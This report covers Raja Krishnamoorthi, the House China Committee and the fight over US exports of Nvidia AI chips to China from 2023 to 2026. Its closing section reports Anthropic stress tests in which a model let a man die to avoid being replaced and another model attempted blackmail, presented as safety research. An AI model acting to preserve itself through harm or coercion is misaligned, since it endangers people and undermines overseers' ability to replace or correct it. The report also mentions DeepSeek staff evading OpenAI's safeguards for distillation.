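# Raja Krishnamoorthi and the Democrats of the House China Committee on AI Chip Exports

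## The committee, its Democratic minority and the joint work with the chairs, 2023 to spring 2025

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), often called the House China Committee, investigates China's economic, technological and military rivalry with the United States. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, from 2023 until January 2026, when Ro Khanna of California succeeded him. The committee's chairs in that time were both Republicans, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin until April 2024 and John Moolenaar of Michigan after him. Krishnamoorthi worked closely with both chairs on the export of American AI chips and of the machines that make them. They pressed the Biden administration and then, in early 2025, the Trump administration for tighter rules.

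The House created the committee on January 10, 2023. The founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), limits the committee to 16 members, and the Speaker appoints no more than seven of them after consulting the minority leader. The committee may investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it has "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution." A member who wants to change export law has to introduce a bill like any other representative, and the bill goes to a standing committee, usually Foreign Affairs. In January 2025, the House renewed the committee for another two years.

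The chair holds most of the formal power. Under the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* for the 2025–26 Congress, the chair calls and presides over hearings, sets the budget, and issues subpoenas without a vote or the ranking member's consent. The ranking member hires and dismisses the minority's staff, may run a separate website, and may call one witness to a hearing, or two if the chair calls more than two. A formal committee report needs a majority vote at a meeting, though any member may file dissenting views with it. The rules don't cover letters, so a ranking member can write to a cabinet secretary or a company at will. But only the chair can follow an unanswered letter with a subpoena, so a Democrat on the committee had good reason to want a Republican to sign with him.

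### Who decides on chip exports

Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. Congress authorised them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations and handles licence applications. BIS also announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an exporter should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the sale may be approved.

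The Entity List names foreign firms to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence, whereas some other controls apply to a product whoever buys it. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which firms to list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), that committee can add a firm by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change the terms of its listing. Members of Congress have no vote on these decisions, but they can try to persuade or embarrass the officials who make them, or they can legislate.

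On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed a licence requirement on the most powerful AI chips bound for China. The rule applied only to chips that passed both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market for AI processors, responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data more slowly but kept most of the computing power. When BIS extended the restrictions to these chips a year later, Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under the new limits.

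The H20 has limited computing power but strong memory. It performs roughly a seventh as many calculations per second as the H200, a later chip of the same generation. As first sold, however, it had about two-thirds as much memory as the H200 and could read from it more than four-fifths as fast. The next generation, Blackwell, more than doubles the H200's computing power and has larger, faster memory.

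A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip must fetch the model's billions of numerical weights from memory again. The arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting, so memory speed limits how fast the model can produce text. Training processes large batches of text at once, so computing speed counts for more. A chip with little computing power but fast memory can therefore be poor value for training and still very good at running finished models, which engineers call inference. Moolenaar wrote in a July 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), that the H20 beat anything Chinese firms such as Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory.

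The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that the rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted processors but left Chinese firms free to buy huge volumes of high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted that memory in December 2024, but the H20, which comes with its memory built in, stayed on sale.

### The letters of 2023 and 2024

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the slower-link chips on July 28, 2023. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023), they asked that BIS lower the 600-gigabyte threshold far enough to stop "clever engineering" around it, and that the administration consider how to keep Chinese firms from renting the computing power from cloud companies.

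The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further than their first request. On October 17 it abolished the link-speed test, so any chip above the computing threshold needed a licence, however slowly it communicated. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also describes a new limit on "performance density", roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip, which was meant to prevent further workarounds. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the change to cover both the A800 and the H800. BIS only invited public comment on cloud computing.

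It is doubtful how much of this was due to the letter. A Reuters story in the Malay Mail (2023) shows that the administration was already considering stricter limits when the two men wrote, and that chip companies were lobbying against any change. The letter probably helped Commerce resist that lobbying.

The chairs sometimes acted without Krishnamoorthi. Eleven days before the new rules came out, Gallagher and Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of Foreign Affairs, wrote to the White House to complain about Commerce. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), they blamed the bureaucracy that wrote the policies and judged the licences. Krishnamoorthi, who had offered in July to support the Biden administration's efforts, did not sign the letter.

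He did endorse a much broader programme that December. The committee adopted nearly 150 recommendations, titled *Reset, Prevent, Build*, "on an overwhelmingly bipartisan basis", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship* (2023). On export controls, the members wanted more money for BIS on condition that the bureau reform itself, and a rule against foreign militaries using American chips through the cloud, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Select Committee’s Report on Economic Competition with China*. The programme also covered trade, and Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Trump's first term, welcomed it as a call for new and higher tariffs on China.

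Tariffs came up again on January 5, 2024, when Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Raimondo and Katherine Tai, the trade representative, about older and simpler chips. They feared that subsidised Chinese producers would flood the market. According to MeriTalk, they asked whether the government had the authority to impose "component tariffs", duties on Chinese chips inside finished products. Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, was thus on record in favour of tariffs against China, at least for a specific purpose.

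The clearest case of Commerce granting a request concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. On October 16, 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Raimondo to act against three chipmakers they believed were part of a hidden Huawei network: Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn. BIS had put a sister company, PXW, on the Entity List in 2022. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024), the two cited that precedent and argued that the risk of goods ending up with Huawei was the same, because the same Shenzhen state investment group apparently controlled PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, and former Huawei executives ran SwaySure. They wanted to cut the plants off from the American chipmaking equipment the plants still depended on.

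BIS put all three on the Entity List on December 2, with a presumption of denial for license applications involving Qingdao SiEn. BNN Bloomberg's *GOP China Panel Chair Slams US Chip Curbs for Huawei Loopholes* (2024) reported that BIS would review some applications for the other two case by case.

Krishnamoorthi welcomed the rules the day they were issued. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Ranking Member Krishnamoorthi Applauds New Export Controls from Commerce Department* (2024), he said Commerce's controls over the previous two years had "significantly enhanced our nation's security." Two days later Moolenaar wrote to Raimondo on his own. In that letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), he called the listings a positive step, but he attacked the exceptions as loopholes with no national security justification and questioned "the culture at BIS". The two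 men disagreed more about the Biden administration's good faith than about the aim, since both wanted Huawei's suppliers cut off.

In a third joint effort, the two leaders wrote on November 7, 2024, to the five largest makers of chipmaking machines, demanding details of their sales to China. The companies were ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States. Alper and Shepardson of Reuters reported in *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales* that the letters arrived amid resistance to an expected tightening of the rules. The committee later publicly rebuked Lam for failing to provide documents.

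The answers went into a joint report in October 2025. The five firms sold $9.5 billion worth of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). In 2024, such customers accounted for 27% of the five firms' worldwide sales. Such figures are hard to get from outside, and they are perhaps the best argument for using letters to gather information.

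### DeepSeek and the letter to Waltz

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a young company from Hangzhou, released R1, an openly available model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek said training cost $5.6 million, far less than American competitors spend. Technology shares fell, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. CSIS's *DeepSeek* found some merit in that conclusion but rejected the further claim that good AI no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, on Nvidia H800s, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

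President Trump had just ordered a review of the export control system. On January 30, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to his national security advisor, Mike Waltz, listing things for the review to consider. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) contains the full text of the letter.

The two leaders asked Waltz to consider the benefits of restricting the H20, which was still free of controls, and similarly sophisticated chips. They also asked him to crack down on chips designed for inference as well as those for training. They sought limits on Chinese AI systems in the United States, too. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored users' information on servers in China. The leaders wanted procurement rules that would bar federal agencies from acquiring Chinese models, except for intelligence and research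 purposes, and they wanted Waltz to consider using an existing executive order to keep such systems out of critical infrastructure. Finally, they asked for stricter controls on shipments through third countries. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, although Nvidia said most of the goods went to users elsewhere. The leaders wrote that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing unless they were willing to act against transshipment to China.

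They disputed the view that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. They noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the American embargo on high-end chips a major obstacle. They also pointed out that DeepSeek had relied on the H800, which Nvidia built to stay outside the 2022 rule and could sell to China until BIS changed the rule in October 2023. They therefore blamed slow updating of the controls. This argument is reasonable, but they were careless about the hardware. In one paragraph of the letter, DeepSeek's new model makes "extensive use" of the H20, and in the next, the company makes extensive use of the H800.

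Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi each added a statement. Moolenaar wanted to block DeepSeek from operating in the United States altogether, which went beyond the requests in the letter. Krishnamoorthi called export controls and AI innovation "two sides of the same coin."

### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

Eleven weeks later, on April 16, 2025, the two leaders released the House Select Committee on the CCP's report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which calls the company "a profound threat to our nation's security." The report finds that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company; manipulates its answers to suit the CCP; very probably copied American models; and appears to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

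Most of the evidence on chips comes from others. The analytics firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia processors: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, the H800 and the H100. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H20, which makes up half of that total, to China until that same month, and the H800 until late 2023. Only the H100 was banned from the start. The estimate alone is therefore weak evidence of smuggling.

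The committee relied on evidence from Singapore to support its smuggling allegation. Nvidia booked a large share of its sales there, yet physical deliveries to the country made up less than 2% of its revenue. Singaporean police had raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people. The committee wrote that prosecutors had charged three men over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline in its footnote described only fraud charges that media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of Chinese buyers ordering Nvidia's newest chips despite the controls, and a Commerce Department investigation that was still open. The committee produced no shipping record or invoice showing that DeepSeek had received a smuggled chip.

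The committee had firmer evidence on copying because OpenAI had written to it directly. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. Training one model on another's output in this way is called distillation, and OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its output to build competing models. The committee conceded that it was unconfirmed how much data was transmitted through China Mobile. As evidence of censorship, it cited a test in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics.

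The two sides announced the findings in different tones. The majority's release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), quotes Moolenaar calling DeepSeek a weapon in the CCP's arsenal. It also states as fact that DeepSeek trained on unlawfully obtained material, applies the 85% figure to the chatbot's responses in general, and accuses Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "corporate complicity" for ordering a chip that the rules would not cover. The minority's release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek "likely trained" on such material and leaves out both the percentage and the passage on Huang. The Democrats' text is closer to the evidence on these points.

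Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia that day. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025) reports that they asked for information by April 30 about customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and about who ultimately used the chips. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that the products it billed to Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

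### What the two parties wanted in April 2025

The recommendations in *DeepSeek Unmasked* are the best record of the two leaders' common position, since both put their names to them. They wanted to keep every existing chip control and extend the controls to the H20 and other chips that do well in training or inference. They also wanted limits on remote access, meaning the use of American chips over a network, for instance in a data center abroad. Exporters to countries with a high risk of diversion would get a licence only for chips that could verify their own location. Chipmakers might have to track their end users and report them to BIS. People who reported violations would receive protection and a share of the penalty, and BIS would get a larger budget. For chipmaking equipment, the leaders wanted wider controls and closer cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands.

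They also agreed on AI itself, though less specifically. They recommended that the federal government not buy Chinese models or allow them on its devices. They wanted federal agencies to write security standards for the leading American developers, to protect their models from theft and distillation, and to evaluate the most advanced models "for safety and security". They also recommended that the national security agencies monitor China's progress towards artificial general intelligence and prepare contingency plans for it. The recommendations do not include tariffs or any system of licensing or liability for American AI companies.

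The administration had just restricted sales of the H20 to China, as the two leaders had urged in January, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion as a result. But by the end of the year, Trump had agreed to allow exports of both the H20 and the more powerful H200 to China.

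## Krishnamoorthi's opposition to the chip-export reversals of 2025

The ban on selling the H20 to China lasted three months. The Commerce Department imposed it on April 15, 2025, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar had asked for such a restriction in January, and they asked again in the DeepSeek report, which came out the day after the ban. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), a later account by the majority, wrongly places the ban after the report. Between July and December, President Trump loosened chip export restrictions three times, and in August he made some of the sales conditional on a payment. Krishnamoorthi objected to each decision, but the chair no longer signed with him.

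### The July reversal and the letter with Meeks

Jensen Huang of Nvidia met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced it would again apply for licences to sell the H20, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Huang said the government had promised to grant them.

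Officials presented the decision as part of a trade bargain. China had restricted its exports of rare-earth minerals, which go into the magnets that carmakers and weapons makers need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, similarly said in Export Compliance Daily (2025) that each country had things the other wanted.

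Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, replied in a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China (2025) published on July 28. They began with the Export Control Reform Act, under which controls exist to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, or to further American foreign policy. They argued that using export controls as leverage in a commercial negotiation undermines those purposes.

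Krishnamoorthi and Meeks also wrote that Lutnick's and Bessent's remarks contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. At a hearing on June 12, Meeks had asked Kessler whether he had approved any export controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said that BIS bases its controls on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests."

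That goes a little too far. Kessler was talking about why BIS imposes controls, and a government can restrict a chip for security reasons in April and trade the restriction away in July. The letter also makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on Kessler's statement. Either the H20 was as dangerous as the administration had said in April, and the administration was now trading away American security for an advantage in tariff talks, or the chip was harmless, and the administration had cut off a major American company's sales to gain leverage. Bessent had sharpened the dilemma by saying that Huawei and other Chinese firms already had an equivalent chip.

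The two Democrats had legal concerns about procedure as well as purpose. Congress wanted Commerce to weigh the evidence with other departments before changing a control. The *New York Times* had reported that Trump decided by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang, and the two Democrats inferred that he hadn't consulted the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. They wrote that they no longer had confidence that the administration was following the process in the 2018 act. They did not call the reversal illegal, which would have been hard to prove because the passage they quoted allows controls for foreign policy reasons, and an official could describe a deal over magnets as foreign policy.

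Their case about allies was stronger. American limits on chipmaking machines work only if Japan and the Netherlands also restrict their own companies' exports, at some cost to those companies. A government that accepted that cost because Washington cited security has reason to feel foolish when Washington trades away its own controls. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks warned that allies might doubt American sincerity next time, and that every country negotiating with Trump would learn that security measures were negotiable. They didn't explain how they would have got the minerals. They called the dependence on China "a known vulnerability", faulted the administration for being surprised by it, and concluded that the CCP had won the round.

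### A share of the proceeds

Under terms the administration added in August, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that Trump told journalists on August 11 that he had asked Huang for 20% and they had settled on 15%. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the press.

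Krishnamoorthi called charging Nvidia and AMD for permission to sell chips to China "a dangerous misuse of export controls." He said the government should prohibit the sales if they threatened national security. If it charged for them, he argued, China and America's allies would conclude that American principles were "negotiable for the right fee." He demanded to know what legal authority the administration had. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any charge for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, pointed out that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay and were unlikely to sue.

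Krishnamoorthi tried to fill that gap on November 10, when he and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California introduced the BIS License Fee Prohibition Act. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025), the bill would bar the government from collecting or spending any fee connected with an export licence and require it to return the money to the licence holder. The Treasury would then keep no fee from an approved sale, even if no one went to court.

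The White House accused its critics of hypocrisy. Its spokesman Kush Desai told NOTUS, in *Critics of Trump’s Chip Deal Say It’s Undercutting His Efforts*, that Democrats had been missing when the Biden administration let H20s flow to China. The charge has some merit, since Krishnamoorthi had praised the December 2024 rules that left the H20 on sale. But he had asked for restrictions on the chip within days of Trump's inauguration, well before any quarrel over trade deals.

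Not all Democrats shared Krishnamoorthi's view. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, supported granting Nvidia and AMD their licences and objected only to tying the licences to revenue. He said he would rather have the sales happen openly than have China get the same chips in secret.

### The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act

At the same press conference, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of Blackwell. Krishnamoorthi responded on August 22 by introducing a bill with two other Democrats, Ami Bera of California and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii. "Either Congress says ‘yes,’ or it doesn’t go at all," he said, according to South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

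U.S. Congress' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) covers any chip that passes one of several thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total processing performance (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,100 gigabytes a second |
| Speed of links to other chips | 1,100 gigabytes a second |
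| Memory bandwidth and link speed together | 5,100 gigabytes a second |

The H200 far exceeds the bill's limits, as would a Blackwell at half strength, which would still have more computing power. The H20's published specifications give it a processing performance of 2,368 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, both just under the limits, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to cover it. However, its performance density of about 2.9 is over the limit, and a chip needs to exceed only one threshold, so a literal reading of the bill covers the H20 too.

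A sale would need approval from the commerce secretary and then from Congress. The secretary would review it with the secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of national intelligence. They would consider, among other things, military uses, human rights abuses, and whether China could get comparable chips in comparable volume elsewhere. If the secretary found the sale to be in the national interest, Commerce would have 30 days to report to Congress on the chip, its recipient, its intended use and the reasons for approval. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution approving the export.

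Under this design, a sale is blocked if Congress does nothing. Because the report names a specific recipient, each sale would apparently need its own resolution, and the bill has no fast-track procedure for bringing one to a vote, so few sales would go through. The bill makes exceptions for humanitarian purposes, American diplomatic posts and the repair of chips already lawfully sold, and the law would expire after three years. The bill does not restrict remote access, so Chinese companies could have kept renting the same chips abroad, though Krishnamoorthi had called for limits on remote access in the DeepSeek report.

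The bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee on the day he introduced it, and GovInfo (2025), the government's legislative record, lists no later action. Three more Democrats signed on by October 21, but no Republicans did. That December, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of Foreign Affairs, took up congressional review in his own bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares that bill to the oversight of arms sales.

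### Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar also opposed the H20 sales, and he and Krishnamoorthi hardly differed on the facts. In his July 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese buyers could get at home in quantity, rather than with Nvidia's best products. Kessler had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while Moolenaar expected American companies to deploy over 14 million. He also disputed that the H20 was good only for running finished models. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, almost certainly on a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules, which restrict supplies to such machines in China. A cluster of about 4,550 H20s would reach that threshold.

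Moolenaar's remedy, however, accepted that some sales should continue. On August 25, three days after Krishnamoorthi introduced his bill, Moolenaar sent Lutnick a proposal for a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Each year the intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make at commercial scale. BIS would then set limits slightly above that chip's processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and American companies could sell chips up to those limits. Chinese customers would still have a reason to prefer American chips, but would gain little that Huawei couldn't give them.

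A second limit would cap volume, since a country can make up for weak chips by buying many of them. Moolenaar suggested holding China's total AI computing power, including both domestic production and imports, to 10% of America's. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and Chinese factories had supplied 6, BIS could license exports of up to 4 units. The same threshold would apply to Chinese customers who rent American chips through the cloud, and cloud companies would verify those customers' identities and keep records of what they ran.

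As Huawei's chips improve, the threshold rises and American companies may sell better ones, but as Chinese factories make more chips, less of the 10% is left for American companies. If Chinese factories in the example supplied 10 units, Nvidia could sell nothing and Chinese developers could buy only from Huawei, ending the dependence on American hardware that Moolenaar wanted to preserve. BIS would also need a reliable estimate of all the computing power in China, much of which smugglers may have brought in.

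Krishnamoorthi's thresholds use the same technical measures as Moolenaar's but are fixed, and he would have moved the final decision from the administration to Congress. Moolenaar offered Commerce a formula but left the decision with the department. Krishnamoorthi had just watched the president drop a control after one meeting, so he had good reason to think a formula would not be enough. The advantage of Moolenaar's plan was that an administration already determined to sell could have adopted it.

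Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar also wrote to Lutnick in very different tones. Krishnamoorthi, writing with Meeks, told him that the administration had "repeatedly misled the American people" and was risking the country's security for the sake of "President Trump's trade war." Moolenaar wrote, "I know we share the goal", and later, "I completely agree with your goal." On the 15% arrangement, Moolenaar said only that he was concerned and that there were questions about its legal basis, according to Axios (2025). Even this was more than most Republicans would say in public. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* describes Moolenaar as the one China hawk still openly trying to influence the White House on chips. Democrats on several committees wanted Huang to testify about the H20 deal, but Elizabeth Warren's office said that no Republican would support them.

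### The Gulf approvals and the H200

In November the administration authorised exports of tens of thousands of Blackwell-class chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Meeks put their value at about $1 billion. On November 20, Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" because the firms had deep ties to Beijing, and he demanded an immediate briefing (House Select Committee on China, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). He complained that the administration had obtained no guardrails or "meaningful concessions." His complaint about concessions is hard to reconcile with the July letter, in which he had refused to treat chips as something to trade, unless he meant security promises.

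Moolenaar had focused on the terms of a Gulf deal. In a June 27 letter, also published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he asked Lutnick to set the limits in any agreement with the Emirates by total computing power. A cap of 500,000 chips a year, the figure then in the press, would allow increasing computing power as chips improved.

The largest concession came on December 8, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security" (quoted in MeriTalk), with 25% of the revenue going to the U.S. government. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s, chips it described as "integral to modern military applications" (The National, 2025).

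Krishnamoorthi called the sales "a gift to our top strategic competitor." IANS's *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* also quotes him calling for stronger guardrails and more advanced chip capacity in the United States instead. Moolenaar responded after four days with another letter to Lutnick, posted on the website of the House Select Committee on China (2025). He expressed "serious concerns" and asked for a briefing by January 15, but also said he was fully committed to Trump's vision for AI. He attributed the American lead to controls that Trump had put in place, although BIS wrote the main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 under Biden.

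BIS set out the conditions in January 2026. An American laboratory had to test the chips, and a company could send China no more than half the volume it sold at home, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff, which looks like an attempt to get around the ban on licence fees. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo, House Democrats argued that the money still gave the government "a perverse incentive" to approve more chips than was safe.

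### The case for selling

Nvidia and the administration believed that blocking chip sales to China, as the critics wanted, would harm American security. Engineers who build AI models on Nvidia's chips also write code for Nvidia's software, so switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. While Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, most have little reason to switch. If Washington blocks those sales, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and the software they write in the process makes those chips easier to sell to everyone else. Nvidia warned that "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership."

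The other half of the argument is that a Chinese company buying an H20 may not buy a Huawei Ascend, which would leave Huawei with less money and experience for designing its next chip. Sacks made this point in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), adding that the United States was not selling China its latest chips.

By December officials also thought Huawei was catching up. They had concluded that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips, and had estimates that production of the Ascend 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. If China was about to have good chips anyway, refusing to sell the H200 would lose Nvidia a market and gain the United States little time.

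Moolenaar's December letter is the most detailed reply to this. He wrote that CloudMatrix beats the Nvidia system by using more than five times as many chips. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that key parts of the 910C came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Commerce Department had since moved against that supply. He doubted that China could make the chip at scale on its own, "or even at all."

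Hardly any H200s reached China. Kessler told the Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026, that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China did not let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent until August. Each company was understood to have an American license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China. On November 17, days after Huang stepped down, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according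 to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The plan to keep China using American technology failed, at least with the H200, largely because China didn't want to depend on it. Rhodium Group had pointed out after the July reversal that such dependence clashed with Beijing's aim of freeing itself from American suppliers. Huang could fairly reply that Beijing had adopted this aim because of years of American restrictions. As late as April 2026 he was calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the market. Sales figures can't settle that dispute. They can't confirm Krishnamoorthi's fears about the H200 either, because China received too few of the chips to show how its armed forces or AI companies would have used them.

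Huawei has done better than Moolenaar expected. In August 2025 he wrote that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips "for the foreseeable future." Thirteen months later Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Nvidia is selling almost nothing there, so outselling it doesn't take many sales, and Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on general sale only in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

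Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand. This counts against the administration's argument about denying Huawei the market. A company that can sell every chip it makes loses few sales to a competitor, so in the short run a large shipment of H200s would mostly have added to China's computing power.

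## Where Democrats parted from the majority on trade and AI safety, June 2025 to December 2026

On chips, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar disagreed mostly about method. Their parties were further apart on whether the government should also restrain American AI companies. That question came up at a committee hearing on June 25, 2025, less than three weeks before Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales.

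Krishnamoorthi played the members a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called the machines a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention (House Select Committee on the CCP, transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe." He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

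He also asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, about an experiment the company had just published. In the experiment, an AI named Alex let a man named Kyle die after being told that Kyle wanted to replace it. Clark confirmed this but said that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations to study what they do. The experiment was a fair reason to want more testing, though it couldn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

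The bill, as Krishnamoorthi described it, left open who would decide whether a system was aligned, and by what test. The same problem arose when Khanna, then a rank-and-file member, asked Clark whether third-party checks should be mandatory for high-risk AI. Clark thought it was too early to require them because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. He hoped to have standard tests for national security risks within a year.

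Republicans worried more about losing time. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values." Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars. Johnson said he wanted to believe that, then asked Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank. Mahnken agreed that too much attention to safety could slow the country down, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas thought American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. Moolenaar called for an "America first AI policy" with airtight export controls. In a framework the House Select Committee on the CCP published that week, he again emphasized "unleashing American innovators."

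Some members did not fit this pattern. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, found it disturbing that a model had attempted blackmail in another Anthropic test. Moran asked Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, what line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall named AI that can build its own successors, and Moran said he absolutely agreed. Fifteen months later Khanna wanted a worldwide pause on such systems. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to become the superpower of the century, a belief that gives little reason to stop before reaching it.

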